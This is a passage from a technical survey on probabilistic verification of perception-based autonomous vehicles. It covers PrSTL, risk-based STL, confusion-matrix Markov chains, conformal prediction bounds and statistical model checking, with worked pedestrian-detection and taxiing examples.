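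To compute a controller, they describe each obstacle by straight edges whose coefficients have normal distributions. The car is outside the obstacle if it lies beyond at least one edge, and a 0-or-1 variable selects that edge. The program then divides δ among the remaining comparisons and converts each into a margin, as in the stopping example. The division relies on the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. The bound always holds, but the sum is exact only if no two errors can occur together. Jha and colleagues state that it is exact for independent errors, but two independent errors with probability 0.1 each give 0.19, not 0.2.

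They tested the method on a map with uncertain walls and an obstacle in the middle. With δ = 0.01, the planned path led to a collision in 8 of 10,000 simulations with random wall and obstacle positions, about a twelfth of the allowed risk. The simulations drew these positions from the same distributions that the planner assumed, so they confirm the mathematics but not that the distributions are accurate.

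Li, Nuzzo and colleagues also attach the chance constraint to each individual comparison in their stochastic STL (StSTL). They use the logic to write contracts, which state what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee in return. They compute controllers by optimisation with binary variables and conservative approximations of the chance constraints.

*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yoo and Belta, 2015) introduced a different logic, also named PrSTL. It puts a probability operator around a subformula that may itself contain "always" and "eventually", much as PCTL* does. Simple rules give the subformula's probability. The probability of "not ψ" is one minus that of ψ. The probability of "and" is the product of the two probabilities, and that of "always" is the product of the probabilities of all the steps. The probability of "eventually" is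 one minus the product of the steps' failure probabilities.

The controller looks for the plan most likely to succeed. In one example, a drone with three possible actions per step searches for hidden targets over 70 steps, which allows 3⁷⁰, or about 2.5 × 10³³, plans. The program repeatedly extends all its candidate plans by one step and keeps the ten best, so it may discard the best plan early. A decision took about 3 seconds on average.

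The multiplication rules are correct only for independent events. One of Yoo and Belta's examples requires a condition to hold at least once in steps 0 to 3 and at least once in steps 1 to 4, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 in the five steps. Their rules give 0.964, but the two windows share three steps, and the exact value for independent steps is 0.969. That error is small and conservative. For a detector with persistent misses, the error is in the unsafe direction and can be large. Treating the frames of the previous section's Markov chain as independent would underestimate the probability of an encounter with a five-frame gap by a factor of about 6,000.

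Risk-based STL replaces the probability with a risk measure, a function that turns an uncertain quantity into one number. Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that a chance constraint can lead to undesirable decisions. It limits the probability of a violation but ignores its size, so entering a pedestrian's safety zone by 1 cm counts the same as entering it by 2 m. Conditional value at risk, a risk measure that averages over the worst cases, does reflect size. In the paper's logic, the risk of violating "φ and ψ" is the larger of the two formulas' risks, and for "φ or ψ" it is the smaller. "Always" takes the largest risk over time, and "eventually" takes the smallest. A limit on the whole formula's risk therefore becomes the same limit on the risk of individual predicates.

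The case that they work out in full guards against ignorance of the distribution. The limit δ must hold for every distribution with the given mean and covariance, normal or not. The margin is then √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. For the stopping example, with its standard deviation of 0.5 m, the margins are:

| Permitted probability of violation | Margin if the error is normal | Margin for any distribution |
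|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 m | 1.5 m |
| 0.01 | 1.16 m | 5.0 m |
| 0.0001 | 1.86 m | 50 m |

With an allowed violation probability of 1 in 10,000 and no assumption about the shape of the error, the car has to stop 52 m from the pedestrian's estimated position, which rules out driving in a town. Assuming that the error is normally distributed reduces this distance to less than 4 m. At such small probabilities, nearly all of the reduction comes from what the normal distribution implies about rare, large errors. Sadigh and Kapoor propose approximating other distributions by normal ones, but this approximation is least reliable for those errors.

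After adding the margins, Safaoui and colleagues apply an existing STL planner to the average trajectory. They simulated two robots that had to avoid an obstacle while one of them reached a goal, under disturbances with more extreme values than a normal distribution produces. With the margins, 98 of 100 runs reached the goal, compared with 16 without them. The limits were loose, at 0.1 for the obstacle and 0.5 for the goal. The researchers also capped the margins after the first second of each plan, so the formal guarantee does not fully cover the rest.

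*Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to continuous time by planning for the mean and covariance together. Any controller the method finds respects the limits, but the method can fail to find a controller even when one exists.

### Two meanings of "not"

Sadigh and Kapoor define the negation of a predicate as P(−λ < 0) > 1 − ε, so the negation holds only when the opposite comparison is nearly certain. If ε is 0.01, neither the predicate nor its negation holds when P(λ < 0) is between 0.01 and 0.99. They point out that the law of excluded middle, by which a statement or its negation is always true, therefore fails in PrSTL.

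A statement and its negation can never both hold, because ε is at most 0.5. *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) presented an earlier version of the logic that allowed any ε up to 1. In that version, both would hold if ε = 0.8 and P(λ < 0) = 0.5.

The choice of negation affects the running example, because "near → F[0, 0.4 s] detected" means "not near, or detected within 0.4 s". Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.5 to a pedestrian being within 40 m. Under PrSTL's negation, "not near" fails because the probability that the pedestrian is farther away is too low, so the detector has to report the pedestrian within 0.4 s. Under ordinary negation, "not near" would mean only that the probability of "near" is not above 0.99. The formula would then hold without any detection, even if that probability were 0.98. PrSTL's negation is therefore the better choice for a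 safety requirement.

C2TL has separate symbols for a stricter negation and an ordinary one. Jha and colleagues prove that the stricter negation implies the ordinary one when δ is below 0.5. The 2020 version of risk-based STL uses the stricter negation and the 2022 version uses the ordinary one, so copying a formula from one version to the other can change what happens in doubtful cases.

In Yoo and Belta's logic, the probabilities of "ψ" and "not ψ" add up to 1, but the program treats the two as independent when it combines them. If ψ has probability 0.5, "ψ or not ψ" gets a probability of 0.75 instead of 1.

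### "Always" over a hundred steps

Suppose that a plan has 100 steps and that the car is safe at each step with probability 0.99. Up to the difference between "above" and "at least", PrSTL, C2TL and risk-based STL all accept "always safe" at a tolerance of 0.01, because they check the steps one at a time. The probability that the car stays safe through all 100 steps is the joint probability. As with Kurtz and Lin's ten prediction regions, it depends on how the errors relate to one another:

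- If the errors coincide, it is 0.99. A fixed wall comes close to this case, since a wall nearer than the system believes is nearer at every step.
- If the errors are independent, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366.
- If at most one step can fail in any run, it is 0, because the hundred failure probabilities of 0.01 add up to 1.

The union bound has to allow for the last case, so it guarantees nothing above 0.

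"Eventually" has the opposite problem. If a detector misses a pedestrian with probability 0.1 in each frame, independently, it misses five frames in a row with probability 1 in 100,000. But if the predicate "detected" has ε = 0.0001, PrSTL still evaluates "F[0, 0.4 s] detected" as false, because no single frame reaches probability 0.9999. The running example contains both operators, so per-frame probabilities make its "eventually" part too strict and its "always" part too lenient.

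Risk allocation extends the guarantee at each step to "always". The designer sets a total risk for the plan, say 0.01, and gives each of the 100 steps a tolerance of 0.0001. By the union bound, the car is then safe throughout with probability at least 0.99, however the errors depend on one another. In the stopping example, the margin grows from 1.16 m to 1.86 m under the normal assumption, and from 5 m to 50 m without it. Assuming independence would barely help, since it raises the tolerance per step only from 0.0001 to 0.0001005. If the errors in fact coincide, the plan fails with probability 0.0001, a hundredth of the allowed total, so the margin is larger than necessary. Halving the planner's time step also widens the margin, even on the same road, because it doubles the number of steps and halves the tolerance for each.

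Dividing the risk unequally gives a better plan. If only ten of the steps bring the car close to the pedestrian, the designer can give each of those 0.0009 and divide the remaining 0.001 among the other ninety. The margin near the pedestrian falls to 1.56 m. The other steps need 2.1 m, which makes no difference if the car is far away. Jha and colleagues automate this with a program that starts with equal shares, moves risk from constraints with slack to those that limit the plan, and repeats until the cost function improves by less than 1%.

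Even a correct joint limit covers only one plan. A controller that replans at every step carries out only the first action of each plan, so a run of 100 steps combines the first actions of 100 different plans. Limiting the risk of the whole run requires a risk budget, from which the controller subtracts the risk taken at each step. Sadigh and Kapoor's controller has no such budget, and it assumes that an "always" condition holds beyond its planning horizon.

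One can estimate the joint probability directly instead of adding up bounds for single moments. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, sample many trajectories and build a tube, a sequence of regions meant to contain the system's whole future path. In their test with a simulated quadrotor, they used 1,500 trajectories to build the tube and 1,500 new ones to check it. They concluded, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, that a further trajectory leaves the tube at some point with probability at most 0.0912. The bounds for single moments lay between 0.0533 and 0.0846, so adding them up over the 20 or more moments would have given a total above 1 and therefore no guarantee.

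The program computes the best and worst values each comparison could take inside the tube and combines them through the formula to get an interval for the formula's robustness. Robustness is positive if the formula holds, and it is larger when the formula holds by a wider margin. The verdict is "true" if the interval is above zero, "false" if it is below zero, and "undefined" if it contains zero. For the quadrotor's requirements on height and speed, the interval ran from 0.035 to 0.13, so the formula holds with probability at least 0.9088.

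The tube can be reused for other formulas without new samples, and an evaluation took 0.4 s. Sampling the formula's robustness directly took 6.6 s but gave a tighter bound, 0.0222 instead of 0.0912. Both bounds are far above the 1 in 10,000 of the running example. They are guaranteed only if the system in use encounters the same distribution of starting states and disturbances as the samples.

### Belief and frequency

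The bounds in pacSTL concern how often trajectories leave a region. The probability P in PrSTL is instead over α, whose distribution the system's software computes from its sensor data. Engineers call this distribution the system's belief. A PrSTL formula can therefore hold under the system's belief but be false in the world.

Sadigh and Kapoor's experiment contains such a case. A simulated quadrotor flies to a goal below a ceiling whose position it has to learn, and the formula requires it to stay in the safe region with probability above 0.95. The first sensor readings give a wrong estimate of the ceiling's position, so the first plan goes through the ceiling. The quadrotor avoids a collision only because later readings correct the estimate in time.

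A belief is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a probability of 0.9 occur nine times in ten. Networks can be badly calibrated, and small tolerances magnify the error. If the network in the stopping example reports a standard deviation of 0.25 m when the true one is 0.5 m, then for ε = 0.0001 the planner adds a margin of 0.93 m, which is only 1.86 true standard deviations. The car then stops too close with probability 0.03, about 300 times the stated limit, even though the formula holds at every step.

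Pedestrians whom the detector never reports cause a more basic problem, which also affects the earlier sections' formulas over detector output. The C2TL formula for a safe map covers only perceived obstacles, so it is easiest to satisfy when the detector misses everybody. Reference data would include the missed pedestrians, but a car on the road does not have such data.

Defenders of these logics can reply that the defect lies in the belief, which engineers can improve without changing the logic. The most direct step is to recalibrate the network on labelled data, for example by widening its reported uncertainties until they match the observed errors. This helps with pedestrians whom the detector reports in the wrong place, but not with those it never reports, since they have no reported uncertainty to widen. Calibration on average can also hide overconfidence in particular conditions. A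 network that always reports 0.99 confidence is perfectly calibrated overall if it is right 99.9% of the time by day and 90.9% at night, and one case in ten occurs at night.

A more thorough change is to attach beliefs to places. An occupancy grid divides the road into cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. A cell that the sensors have not seen keeps its initial (prior) probability, so a missing report no longer counts as proof that the road is empty. Yoo and Belta's drone maintains similar probabilities for its targets. In one simulation a target is in view at step 10, but the noisy camera fails to detect him. The drone lowers the probability that he is there without setting it to zero, keeps searching and finds him at step 29. However, the drone is given the number of targets in advance, while the number of pedestrians in a street is unknown to a car.

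Frames without a report should lower the probability that a person is present by an amount that depends on how the detector's misses cluster. Suppose the prior probability that a person is standing in a dark patch of road is 1 in 100, and that the detector misses such a person in one frame in five and never raises a false alarm. One frame without a report lowers the probability to about 0.002. If misses are independent, five such frames lower it to about 3 in a million, well below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the detector instead misses the same fifth of people in every frame because of their dark clothes, the later frames add no information, and the probability stays at about 0.002, 20 times the limit.

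Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues, in *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, extend the belief to a map whose landmarks have uncertain positions and classes, so the formula can allow for an object that the robot has located or classified wrongly. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) survey temporal logic in robotics in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, and present PrSTL and risk-based STL as ways of handling uncertainty. They also warn that many assumptions behind automatic controller design, such as perfect models of the robot and its environment, do not hold in practice. This warning applies to a belief about unseen people, because that belief is also a model of the environment.

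When a parked van would hide a person from the sensors, the estimated probability that someone steps out as the car passes depends only on the prior. If that prior is 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the car has to slow down at every van enough to stop in time. If the prior is 1 in 20,000, the car may pass at full speed, but over 100 vans the probability that someone steps out is about 0.5%. The prior should be the frequency measured on the roads where the car will drive, but the labels used to measure it also miss some of the hidden people.

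## Checking a whole system through a model of its perception errors

Engineers can also check a system before it drives by estimating how often its controller and vehicle will reach an unsafe state when the detector makes its usual errors. The detector and vehicle form a closed loop, because each report from the detector changes how the vehicle moves, and the movement changes what the camera records next. A model checker needs a mathematical description of every part of this loop. Equations describe the controller and the vehicle, but nobody can write down all the images that a street may produce, and a modern network has millions of parameters.

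A perception error model replaces both the camera and the network with a table of probabilities α(s, r), where s is the true state, such as "pedestrian at 30 m", and r is the state that the network reports. One true state can produce many images, depending on light, weather and dirt on the lens, and α(s, r) is the share of those images for which the network reports r. To estimate it, engineers label test images with the true state, count the reports for each state and divide by the number of images of that state. The counts form a confusion matrix, which most developers already compute when they evaluate a network.

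### An aircraft on a taxiway

In 2023 Păsăreanu and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the whole path from test images to a verdict in PCTL. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates two numbers from each camera image: the distance from the centre line and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. The researchers sorted the distance into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the heading into three. They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. For the heading, they obtained these counts:

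| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing the top row by 7,035 gives 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021, so when the aircraft points straight ahead, the network reports a left heading in about three images out of ten. A similar table with five rows describes the reported position. Together the two tables hold 34 probabilities, regardless of the network's size.

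At each step, the Markov chain draws a reported position and a reported heading from the rows for the true state. The controller, a fixed table, then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right, and the aircraft moves to a new position and heading. If the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, multiplying the entries of the two tables gives a probability of 0.27 that the controller turns it right and 0.12 that it turns it left, so it makes a needless turn in 39% of cases. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. The network recognises that heading in only 52% of images. With probability 0.037, the reports lead the controller to turn right again, which takes the aircraft beyond the permitted angle.

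The researchers asked PRISM for two probabilities:

- P=?[F(cte = −1)], the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway, which means straying more than 8 m from the centre line ("cte" stands for cross-track error);
- P=?[F(he = −1)], the probability that its heading error ever exceeds 35°, beyond which it would be hard to manoeuvre.

Calculated from the published chain, the probability of leaving the taxiway within the first three moves is 0.9%, and the probability of turning too far is 1.7%. The aircraft cannot leave before the third move because it has to pass through two position classes first. Both probabilities are far too high for a real aircraft. They result from a network that reports the right position class for 62% of images and the right heading class for 70%, and from a model of the aircraft in which every turn changes the heading by a whole class.

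Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They trained decision trees on 5,554 other images to find patterns of neuron values that occurred only when the position estimate was off by more than 1 m or the heading by more than 5°. The system discards any image that produces such a pattern and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. New confusion matrices for those images show higher accuracy. For example, the network recognises a straight heading in 72.7% of them instead of 67.5%. Over three moves, the guard roughly halves the probability of leaving the taxiway, to about 0.4%, and that of turning too far, to about 0.8%.

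In the chain, the guard rejects each new image with probability 0.179, whether or not it rejected the one before. Ten rejections in a row then have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so the chain predicts that the guard will cause almost no aborts. But if low sun on the lens caused the first rejection, the guard will probably reject the next image too, and the aircraft will abort much more often than predicted.

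All of these results were computed as if the measured shares were the true probabilities. To account for the limited data, the researchers used FACT, a tool that takes the counts behind each row and returns a confidence interval for the PCTL probability. They computed intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and these were narrower with the guard than without it. FACT could not analyse more than three moves within two hours, whereas PRISM analysed a horizon of 30 steps in less than 0.1 s.

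FACT also had two weaknesses that matter for rare failures. First, it could finish only if the researchers left out every transition that never appeared in the data, such as a left heading reported as right, even though zero errors in 2,101 images are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1 in 700. In a small case that FACT could solve with and without these transitions, leaving them out barely changed the interval, but the failures in that case were common ones. Second, when the researchers computed the probability of an abort, which is around one in a million, the intervals no longer widened steadily as the confidence level rose. The researchers suspected that the optimisation program inside FACT could not handle such small numbers.

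### From a system requirement back to a recall

Two years before the taxiing study, Badithela and colleagues built Markov chains from confusion matrices for a car that must stop beside a pedestrian on the pavement. They calculated the probability that the car satisfies its requirements from these matrices. They left the reverse problem, finding which matrices are good enough for a given requirement, to future work. In one of their cases, a short formula gives the answer.

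The road consists of cells, and the car starts at a speed of 10 cells per step. It can change its speed by only one per step, so it needs ten steps to stop, and those ten steps bring it exactly to the right cell. It therefore has to slow down at every step. In the first nine steps it does so if the network reports either "pedestrian" or "object", because the controller slows down for both. In the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. With the authors' first confusion matrix, the network reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with 2/15 and "empty" with 3/15. The car then stops with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, which is about 0.09. (The paper prints 0.895, a slip by a factor of ten.)

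In a second family of matrices, the network reports a pedestrian correctly with probability r, the recall, and divides its errors equally between "object" and "empty". The probability of stopping is then r × ((1 + r)/2)⁹. Solving for r turns a requirement on the car into a requirement on the network:

| Recall for pedestrians | Probability that the car stops |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.946 |
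| 0.9982 | 0.99 |
| 0.999982 | 0.9999 |

The car needs a recall of about 99.8% to stop for the pedestrian in 99% of cases. With a recall of 90%, which would look respectable on many benchmarks, it fails to stop almost half the time.

The requirement that the car not stop without a pedestrian also limits false alarms. A car that never exceeds one cell per step stops beside a harmless object only if the network outputs "pedestrian" in the single step that decides. The first matrix gives this error a probability of 2/15, so the car drives on with probability 13/15, or 0.87. To raise that to 0.99, the network can mistake an object for a pedestrian in at most 1 image in 100. In the second family of matrices, this corresponds to a precision (the share of "pedestrian" outputs that are correct) of about 0.98 when the recall is 0.998. Changing the detector's score threshold improves precision or recall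 but worsens the other, so there may be no threshold that satisfies both requirements. In that case, the engineers have to improve the network or give the car more room to brake.

The running example has a looser requirement, because one detection in any five consecutive frames is enough. In the Markov chain from the section on temporal logics, the probability that a run of missed frames starts before the pedestrian leaves is 1/3. If q is the probability that one missed frame follows another, an encounter fails with probability f = q⁴/(2 + q⁴). For f to be at most 1 in 10,000, q must be at most 0.119, so after a miss the detector must find the pedestrian in the next frame at least 88% of the time.

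### Intervals in place of estimates

An estimate of q is uncertain, and raising q to the fourth power magnifies the uncertainty. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 missed frames, 100 of which are followed by another miss. The estimate is then 0.1, the value in the earlier chain, for which f is 0.5 in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for q is 0.082 to 0.120, over which f ranges from 0.2 to 1.05 in 10,000. The data therefore do not show that the requirement holds, even if all the other probabilities in the chain are exactly right.

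An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) applies this reasoning to every step of a model. Each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. Some choices may have no probabilities, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. The model checker finds the probabilities within the limits, and the choices, that make the property least likely. The resulting probability is a lower bound. It finds an upper bound by making the property as likely as possible.

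*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds such models in three steps for a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. The car brakes only while its detector reports the obstacle.

The first step is to divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 m wide. The next is to count the detections in each bin and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval that contains the true proportion with at least the stated probability. All the intervals have to be right at once, so the union bound is used to divide the allowed error probability among the bins. For an overall confidence of 95% with 40 bins, each interval needs a confidence of 99.875%.

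The third step accounts for variation within a bin. In one of the researchers' experiments, the detector is simulated by a formula, and its detection probability falls from 0.62 at 30 m to 0.50 at 35 m. The counts for that bin estimate an average between these values, which is too high for a car at 35 m. The researchers therefore fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, measure how much it changes across the bin, here 0.12, and widen the confidence interval by that amount at both ends. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer data points, so their confidence intervals are wider before this step.

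A second model describes the car's motion. It rounds distances to bins, so a car somewhere in a bin may reach either of two bins next. The model leaves that choice open, and the model checker takes the worse case. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the computed bounds with the chosen confidence, as long as the widening is at least as large as the true variation in each bin. This condition can fail if the obstacle merges with the background at one particular distance, because detection dips there and a smooth curve would not show it.

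The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and the object-recognition network YOLO11. The detection data came from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 images. The braking system then drove 500 times, starting 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70 at 95% confidence. The bounds from the full method contained this range for every bin width. Without the widening step, they contained it only when the bins were narrow. A model that used the measured shares directly, as earlier studies had, never contained it.

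The method may owe some of this success to its wide margins, since its bounds loosen as the bins grow. Two features of the data suggest that it needs these margins. Each approach contributes about nine images of nearly the same view to a 5 m bin, but the Clopper–Pearson formula counts every image as an independent draw. If the nine images usually agree, a bin holds the equivalent of 500 independent draws instead of about 4,300, and the interval should be about three times as wide. The detection data also come from a car moving at a steady 6 m/s, while the test car approaches at 20 m/s and pitches forward when it brakes. The model cannot represent a detector that performs worse in those conditions.

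### Error bounds with stated coverage

Engineers can bound the perception error instead of estimating how often each error occurs. They choose a bound that contains the error with a stated probability, called the coverage, then check that the system is safe for every error within the bound. Conformal prediction provides such a bound without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution.

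The split version sets aside n calibration examples that played no part in training. For each one, engineers record the size of the error, called its score, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. To be wrong with probability at most α, called the miscoverage, they take the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. The proof relies on the examples and the new case being exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions among the others, so it exceeds the 95th smallest of 99 with probability at most 5 in 100.

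The formula gives a finite bound only if α is at least 1/(n + 1). For a smaller α, the position is n + 1, but there are only n scores, so the bound is infinite. With 99 examples, α therefore has to be at least 1%. For the 1 in 10,000 of the running example, n has to be at least 9,999, and with exactly that many examples the bound is the largest error in the set. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. For one particular set of 9,999 independent examples, the probability that a new error exceeds the bound more often than 1 time in 10,000 is about 37%, so a claim with 95% confidence needs more data.

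Consecutive frames of a drive are not exchangeable with those of other drives, so conformal methods for moving systems treat a whole trajectory as one example. The simplest score is the largest error in the trajectory, but this gives a single bound that is loose where the detector is accurate. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., December 2025) divides the state space into regions and computes a separate bound for each one. The score in a region is the largest error that a trajectory makes while it is there. Each region receives a share of the total miscoverage α, so by the union bound all the regional bounds hold together over the whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − α. A genetic algorithm chooses the region borders using trajectories kept separate from the calibration data, since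 borders fitted to that data would make the bounds too tight.

Next, reachability analysis computes the set of all states the system could be in after each move, given any errors within the bounds. The system is safe with probability at least 1 − α if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. The sets grow as errors accumulate, so loose bounds soon make the analysis useless.

Geng and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must build up speed on one hill to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. They simulated 4,000 trajectories of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The target coverage was 95%. They compared their method with an earlier one that gives each time step its own bound.

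| Method | Total size of the reachable sets | Coverage on test trajectories | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Bounds by time step (best result) | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

With seven regions, the sets are 21% smaller than with the best bounds by time step. Both coverage figures lie within the random variation expected from 2,000 test trajectories and 1,500 calibration trajectories, so the difference between them means little. The smaller sets take five times as long to compute, because a set that crosses a border between regions splits into branches that the program must follow separately. With two or three regions, the method did worse than the earlier one.

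The lower limit of 1/(n + 1) applies to each share of the miscoverage. If Geng and colleagues had divided their 5% equally among the 90 time steps, each step would have needed 1,799 calibration trajectories, more than the 1,500 they had. Dividing the running example's 1 in 10,000 equally among seven regions would require 69,999 calibration trajectories through each region.

This scheme does not directly cover missed pedestrians, because a person the detector never reports has no position error. One can instead use another score, such as the longest run of missed frames in an encounter. With 9,999 encounters, the conformal bound at 1 in 10,000 is then the longest run observed, and the requirement is met if that run is at most four frames. This amounts to checking that none of the 9,999 encounters failed.

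### Perception contracts

A perception contract works in the same two stages and starts from the system's needs. It assigns a set of allowed reports to each true state. A detector conforms to the contract if its report is always in the set for the current state. The contract is correct if the controller keeps the system safe whichever allowed report it receives. A detector that conforms to a correct contract is therefore good enough for that controller. Engineers prove correctness from the equations of the vehicle and the controller, but they can check conformance only on data because it depends on the network and the camera. Researchers have used contracts to verify lane keeping, automated drone landing and formation flight.

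*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract while the car is driving. The car does not know its true state, so the system works backwards from the detector's report to the set of all states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous state in the set were the true one. If the detector puts the car ahead at 30 m, and distances from 22 m to 33 m could have led to that report, the controller assumes 22 m. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe if the true state is always in the set.

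The CARLA test combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios, in which a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With perception by two networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, the car collided or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and these trips took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the remaining 12, the true state was at times outside the computed set, according to the logs.

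The sets come from a Bayesian neural network, which returns a spread of possible answers instead of one. Miao and colleagues trained it on pairs of true and reported states from three hours of simulated driving. On new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The proof assumes that it always does, so the proof doesn't cover the rescued scenarios, which are only experimental successes. A conformal bound calibrated on whole drives would at least limit the probability that the true state falls outside the set.

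### What the error models take for granted

In a Markov chain built from a confusion matrix, the errors at different steps are independent given the true states. Real errors persist, and whether this helps or harms depends on the requirement. In Badithela's example, the car stops with probability 0.09 if each of its ten reports is drawn independently. If the pedestrian's appearance instead fixes one report for the whole approach, the car stops with probability 0.67, the probability that the report is "pedestrian". Persistence is dangerous in the running example, as the earlier Markov chain showed. Engineers can account for persistence by adding memory to the state, as with the miss counter in the earlier section, or by treating whole trajectories as single examples, as Geng and colleagues do.

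All these methods also assume that the distribution of images does not change. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and call relaxing it an important task for future research. The network in Geng and colleagues' experiment was trained on sharp images and tested on blurred ones, which they describe as a test under distribution shift. But the calibration images were blurred in the same way as the test images, so the experiment does not show what happens when conditions change after calibration. A new controller can also change the distribution by steering the vehicle into states it rarely visited before, so Geng and colleagues collect their trajectories with the controller they verify.

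The most easily overlooked assumption is that the state contains everything that affects the errors. The taxiing model has no variable for light or weather, so its chain in effect draws new weather for every image. In the earlier example of day and night driving, q is 0.1 by day and 0.2 at night. With one encounter in ten at night, the failure probability is 1.25 in 10,000, which is over the limit. An engineer who pools all the missed frames will measure q as 0.111 and compute a failure probability of 0.76 in 10,000, which is under the limit. The pooled q is an accurate average, but applying it to every encounter underestimates the failure probability because most failures happen at night.

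Adding a variable for light to the state corrects this, but every new variable divides the data among more rows. Păsăreanu and colleagues had only 398 images with the aircraft far to the left of the line. Splitting them among four kinds of weather would leave about 100 in each row and make the confidence intervals roughly twice as wide.

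## Statistical model checking from sampled runs

In statistical model checking (SMC), the engineer runs the whole system with the real detector in the loop and so doesn't need a table of perception errors. If the detector's misses persist from frame to frame, they also persist in the sampled runs, so the engineer doesn't have to model the persistence.

### The procedure

1. The engineer draws a run from a simulator or a set of recordings.
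2. A monitor, which is a program that evaluates the formula on a run, returns "pass" or "fail". In the running example, it returns "fail" if a near pedestrian's gap without a report reaches five frames.
3. The engineer repeats this for many independent runs and counts the failures.
4. A statistical method turns the count into a statement about the failure probability p, with a limit on how often such statements are wrong.

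The monitor labels each run pass or fail, with an unknown probability p of failure. The number of failures x in n independent runs therefore has a binomial distribution, however complicated the system is. The number of runs needed depends on p and on the precision and confidence required, but not on the number of states or network parameters. Younes and Simmons (2006), in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, contrast this with numerical methods, which scale poorly with the size of the model and work only for restricted classes of system. However, SMC can only bound the probability of a wrong verdict, not rule one out.

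SMC requires that each run end after a finite time, so that the monitor can finish, and that the runs come from a definite distribution. The result applies only to that distribution. Kurtz and Lin, for example, represent perception errors by adding normally distributed noise to the obstacle's observed positions. Their simulated sensor never loses the obstacle, so the probability they estimate does not account for missed detections.

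A simulator can supply more runs on demand, while a set of recordings has a fixed size. The recorded car also does not react to the detector under test, so recordings can show that the detector missed a pedestrian for five frames, but not whether the car would then have braked in time.

SMC can estimate p or test whether p is at most q. These tasks correspond to the forms P=?[ψ] and P≤q[ψ] from the earlier sections. PRISM offers four SMC methods. Three are intended mainly for estimation, and the fourth, the sequential probability ratio test, works only for testing.

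### Estimating the failure probability

The simplest method fixes the number of runs in advance. Okamoto proved in 1959 that the observed share of failures exceeds p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The same bound applies to errors in the other direction. If the permitted probability of error is δ, each direction gets δ/2, and solving e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ/2 for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

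This is also known as the Hoeffding or Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. For 95% confidence, it requires 18,445 runs for a precision of ±0.01 and 184 million for a precision of ±0.0001, which is equal to the limit in the running example.

The bound is wasteful because it has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where outcomes vary most. The standard deviation of a single trial is 0.5 there but only 0.01 at p = 1 in 10,000.

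The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. Its upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the value at which x or more would have probability δ/2. If B(u; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability u, the interval is

[ B(δ/2; x, n − x + 1), B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, n − x) ]

The lower limit is 0 if there are no failures.

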